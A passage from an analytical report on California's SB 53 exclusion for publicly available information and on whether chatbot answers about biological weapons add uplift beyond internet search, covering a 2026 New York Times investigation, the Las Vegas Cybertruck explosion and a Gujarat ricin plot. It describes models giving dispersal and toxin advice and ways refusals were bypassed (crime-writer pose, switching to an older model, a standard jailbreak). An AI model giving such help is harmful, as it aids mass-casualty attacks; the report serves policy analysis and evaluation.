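| Advice on the user's failed step | General causes excluded, diagnosis probably not | Not excluded |

An answer that falls outside the exclusion is not necessarily a catastrophic risk. The state would still have to show that the model gave expert-level help and that the risk of mass harm was foreseeable and material. In the third case, a wrong diagnosis might set the user back, and the risk from it could be small even though nothing similar is public.

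### Guidance and enforcement

SB 53's duties are now in effect, according to the National Law Review. It is unclear whether California has issued guidance on the exclusion or brought a case that depended on it. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a statement about catastrophic risk doesn't count as false or misleading if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Because the wording is so open, a developer that honestly searched for public sources could often meet that standard even if a court later disagreed with its conclusion.

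The state's yearly review may not clarify the exclusion, because the definition of "catastrophic risk" is not among those it has to cover. By January 2027, the Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

From the same month, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. If a developer decides that the exclusion applies and reports nothing, the office will learn of the incident only if someone else reports it, as members of the public may. Even then, the office will anonymize the incident and combine it with others in the summary, so readers may not learn how the developer interpreted "substantially similar".

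### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a comparable bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. That September, before New York's governor had decided whether to sign it, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared it with SB 53. The committee found that the bills defined the relevant risks similarly but differed on reporting deadlines and penalties. New York's bill allowed 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones.

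The comparison doesn't mention an exclusion for public information, but this is weak evidence that New York's bill lacked one. Most of the same comparison appears in the committee's July analysis, which was written before SB 53 had an exclusion to compare. The committee also didn't have New York's final text and didn't discuss Illinois' SB 315. California's law doesn't show whether either state has such a clause or how it is worded.

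Without an exclusion, a developer might reach a similar result if the law requires the model to have materially contributed to the harm, by arguing that the attacker would have succeeded anyway using public sources. That argument depends on what the attacker could have found and done, not on how closely a page resembles the answer. For the ranked plan, the question would be whether this attacker could have chosen the right method using only the twenty papers. Trials with an internet-only group would help answer that, whereas under California's exclusion a single matching page might be enough.

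## The 2026 chatbot transcripts and the reply that the information was public

California's law specifies what kind of public source counts, but AI companies usually don't define "public" when they tell journalists that dangerous information was already public. In April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to an investigation of alarming chatbot conversations and made three different claims.

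### What the scientists shared

The New York Times published Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* on 29 April. The article used more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had given the newspaper. AI companies had enlisted some of these experts to look for catastrophic risks in their products. According to The Star's full reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, the chatbots described how to buy genetic material, turn it into weapons and release them in public places.

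Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provided several of the conversations. ChatGPT told him how to spread biological material over a city, Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Anthropic's Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, described a session with an unreleased chatbot, which he could not name because of a confidentiality agreement. He said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask".

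The users obtained these answers in several ways, and only one involved what the Times called a jailbreak.

| Conversation | What the user did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Esvelt's chats in general | Asked as a scientist, or posed as a crime writer or an ethicist | Gave the answers described above |
| Esvelt's questions about dispersal from the air | Kept asking after warnings | Declined to model biological material, then modelled pollen |
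| A Midwestern scientist's request to Google's Deep Research | Asked directly for a protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic | Wrote 8,000 words, not all of them accurate |
| The Times's questions about a crop disease | Switched to an older version of Claude, as the newer one suggested | Answered in detail after the newer version had refused |
| The Times's test of ChatGPT | Used a standard jailbreak | Discussed details of a lethal virus |

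Posing as a crime writer could also be a jailbreak if the model would have refused the same question without the pose. Nobody reports asking the question both with and without it. Whether the pose was a jailbreak affects the value of the answer, because some jailbreaks make models less accurate.

The article does not say how many conversations the scientists held to get these transcripts. Fifteen alarming answers from 150 attempts would be a rate of 10%, while fifteen from 15,000 would be 0.1%. The transcripts therefore show that chatbots sometimes give such answers, but not how often.

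### What the outside experts judged

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed ways to spread infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. He said experienced attackers often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it.

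Other experts pointed to published research, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Another study, in *Science*, found that AI tools could produce thousands of variants of dangerous genetic sequences that DNA suppliers' screening software failed to detect. Neither study examined the transcripts.

Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus by following instructions. He compared the task to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch. The article also alludes to the laboratory trial with novices as a reason for doubt. But Palacios, like Kuhn, was concerned about experienced people using AI.

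These are informed opinions about whether the content was realistic and who might use it. The article does not report scores from the seven experts or how many of them found the conversations dangerous. It also does not mention anyone asking them how much of the content a comparable person could have found by searching.

### Three companies, three claims

All three companies said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. In their separate replies, they also made further points, which differed between companies.

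| Company | Its claim | Baseline or outcome | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's information was publicly available and not harmful | Whether the content appears in public sources | Dated sources that match the answers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's dispersal answer did not "meaningfully increase" the ability to cause harm | What a person can do with the model and without it | People doing the same task with and without the answer |
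| Anthropic | Plausible text is far from what someone needs to act | Whether the person can carry out the task | A check of the answer's accuracy, then a hands-on trial |

Google's reply combines a claim about whether the information was public with a claim about whether it was harmful. These are separate claims, because public information can still be harmful. Google's own biologists made the assessment, and the reply as reported doesn't include their sources, how long they searched or what they counted as a match. The reply concerned conversations with an earlier Gemini model. For the pandemic virus protocol, Google said instead that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries. That statement is about safeguards and doesn't establish whether the protocol was public.

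OpenAI's reply is about uplift, but OpenAI didn't specify whose ability it meant or what that person would use instead. If the spokesperson meant the novice in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, she and Kuhn could both be right, since the answer might be useless to a novice but help a skilled biologist. The reply could also be true even if the information had never been public, for instance because the information was wrong.

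Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disputed Esvelt's view that a biologist could fairly easily adapt Claude's toxin, which targeted rodents, to people. She didn't compare Claude with internet search. Her general point about text also applies to a textbook, which doesn't give a reader equipment or manual skill either. So her point isn't evidence that Claude added nothing beyond what a textbook offers, and it could be true even if nobody had ever published the recipe.

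*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) loses these distinctions when it reports that "developers" denied meaningfully increasing an untrained person's ability to cause harm. In the Times article, only OpenAI used that phrase, and its spokesperson said "someone's ability", without mentioning training. Adding "untrained" changes an unspecified baseline to a novice's, which is much easier for the company to defend.

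### Reactions to the investigation

The day after publication, a University of Virginia newsletter, *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)*, said the investigation "will (and should) make the rounds". It highlighted the strategic details that chatbots had volunteered and noted that older, less guarded models were still available.

In August, Alexe defended the investigation's main concern more cautiously. She argued that chatbots can help people who have some relevant background to assemble public information, check whether a plan is feasible and gain confidence. But she accepted that these people would still need materials, facilities and practical experience, and warned against "overreading chat outputs".

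Sceptics quoted in the Times article objected that chatbots repeat what is online and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. Others worried that restricting models would hold back medicine. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, saw "tremendous upside" in biological AI but acknowledged that the latest version of his model could invent lethal toxins.

Some of the criticism predates the investigation. In September 2024, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that headlines made sophisticated biological weapons seem within any malicious person's reach, citing a Times opinion piece among their examples. The complaint also applies to the 2026 headline, which says that chatbots told scientists "how to make" such weapons, although experts in the article doubted that amateurs could make them. It does not refute Kuhn's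 narrower worry about skilled biologists. Scientists were still divided in September 2026, when *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI creates biological weapons"), in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reported that quite a few considered existing safeguards sufficient.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ordinary users, rather than invited experts, had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI employees said that high school biology students could follow some of the guides it gave. This weakens the objection that only an expert can get such answers. But those guides may be copies of ones already online, so the employees' remark is evidence about the skill required and doesn't show whether the information was already public.

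### The search that neither side published

Neither the Times nor the companies appear to have published a test that timed a comparable person searching for the same content. Such a test could have directly supported or undermined Google's claim, and would have been relevant to OpenAI's.

Alexe did something similar with another chatbot, DeepAI. She posed as a crime writer, asked about spreading a virus and compared the answers with the scientific literature. She found them broadly consistent with public knowledge of how the virus is built and reproduces. This supports the accuracy of the answers, but she had them before she looked for sources, as do the AI judges that search the web.

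An independent body could run the missing comparison in five steps:

1. It collects every conversation from the scientists' tests, including those in which the model refused, and draws a random sample.
2. It gives the users' original questions to vetted searchers who have not seen the transcripts. They may use the web and a library, with AI tools blocked.
3. The searchers write their best answers and save copies after ten minutes, one hour and eight hours.
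4. An editor puts the chatbot's answers and the searchers' answers into the same plain format, removing warnings, links and stock phrases.
5. Experts grade all the answers for accuracy, completeness and practical value, without knowing which came from a chatbot. They then guess the source of each.

The guesses test whether the grading was blind. If the experts identify the source about half the time, the formatting has hidden it. If they are right 90% of the time, their opinion of chatbots may have affected the grades.

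Esvelt knew which questions to ask and could steer the conversation, so a fair comparison of his transcripts with internet search needs searchers with similar training. To learn what a novice would gain, researchers would have to test novices with both the chatbot and the search engine.

The chatbot also volunteered advice that Relman had not asked for, which is hard to compare with a search baseline. A searcher given only Relman's questions would have no reason to look for that advice, and telling the searcher to look for it would give away the idea. The graders could mark unrequested advice separately to show readers how much of the chatbot's lead came from it.

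The organisers should also exclude web pages newer than each conversation, since the Times article prompted further discussion online. They would need to keep the answers secret, because compiling good instructions for a weapon creates the same danger they are trying to measure. They could still publish the scores, the searchers' qualifications and the time limits.

Suppose the chatbot's answers score 7 out of 10, while the searchers' answers score 3 after ten minutes, 5 after an hour and 7 after eight hours. Google could then say with some justification that equally useful information was public. But the chatbot would have saved about a day's work, which would meaningfully increase someone's ability only if a day of reading would have stopped them. Anthropic's claim would remain untested, because nobody would have tried to act on the answers.

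A dozen transcripts would support only a rough conclusion. If search were as good as the chatbot, graders would prefer the chatbot's answer in at least 9 of 12 cases about 7% of the time. The chatbot would have to win 10 of the 12 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Using several searchers per transcript would make each comparison more reliable, but it would not make the dozen transcripts more representative.

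### The Las Vegas explosion

OpenAI had already said after an attack in January 2025 that ChatGPT's information was public. On New Year's Day, a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. According to the Associated Press's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

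OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The database's own summary, *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning*, describes the information as "reportedly general" and available elsewhere, but does not cite an independent search confirming this.

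Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, reasoned that the information was available elsewhere because it came from the internet. But she noted that the public knew only Livelsberger's questions, not ChatGPT's answers. So nobody outside the company and the investigation could check how closely the answers matched a public page.

*Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025) describes a reporter putting the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, which answered 21 in depth and refused one under its usage policies. This took less than eight minutes. The article reports no matching attempt with a search engine. If each question had taken three minutes to search, the whole list would have taken about 66 minutes, so ChatGPT would have saved roughly an hour. That probably mattered little to someone who spent several days on an attack, particularly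 a Green Beret.

The experts the newspaper consulted applied different standards. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University saw nothing that Livelsberger could not have found elsewhere, but said hard-to-get information about a biological weapon would have worried him. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University said people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago, though he added that a chatbot spares the user from sorting through search results. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, thought ChatGPT should have refused questions like these. She said an answer that a developer wanted its model to refuse was "bad in and of itself" because it exposed weak controls, an objection that would hold even if the answer provided no uplift.

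### The ricin arrest in Gujarat

The Times article also mentions a doctor whom police in the Indian state of Gujarat accused of trying to extract ricin, a poison found in castor beans, for the Islamic State group. It dates his arrest to August 2025, but Mint's *3 arrested in Gujarat over major terror plot involving ‘ricin’ poison* dates it to 7 November. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* also places it in November, so August is probably a mistake.

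A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, "based on public reports", he had looked for information already accessible online. This Gujarat reply is weaker than OpenAI's Las Vegas statement, which described what ChatGPT had answered, because it describes only what the doctor sought and attributes that to news reports rather than the company's records. Google said it did not have enough information to comment.

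Because the doctor's Google searches also used AI, a baseline for this case would have to exclude more than ChatGPT. He also appears to have had human help. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) says that a foreign handler gave him detailed instructions for preparing the poison, while he used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and suppliers. The assessment is more a lead than firm evidence, because software drafted it from press reports. Hindustan Times reports that India's National Investigation Agency also alleges that the accused worked under foreign handlers. If the handler supplied the method, removing ChatGPT might only have slowed the doctor's search for suppliers.

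He had started the process but not completed it, according to an official quoted in ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*. The official said the process "seemed to be perfect", but forensic tests had yet to establish how pure the product was. Even if tests confirmed the official's view, investigators would still need to work out what he learned from the handler, the group's own literature, search and ChatGPT.

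### Why neither use nor availability settles the question

People may choose a chatbot because it is familiar or fast, even when a search engine would have served them just as well. As chatbots become more common, police will find records of their use in more suspects' histories, whether or not the chatbots helped. If 40% of the population used chatbots for research and the tools gave attackers no advantage, about 40% of attackers would probably have used one. If use in the population rose to 80%, the number of cases with a chatbot in the evidence would double, but the number of attacks would stay the same.

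Evidence that someone used a chatbot can still help investigators decide which answers to examine, and it may show where the person was stuck. If a suspect had failed repeatedly with public instructions and then succeeded after following a chatbot's correction, this would be much better evidence of uplift than a list of questions. It would still not prove that only the chatbot could have provided the correction.

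The reply that the information was public has the opposite weakness, because many people fail to use what they can find. Alexe cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators made crude preparations of very low purity. Most of those years came before chatbots, so a ricin plot that involves ChatGPT might have happened without it. But the failures show that access to instructions was often not enough. A chatbot that explained why an attempt had failed could therefore help a great deal, even if it used only public facts.
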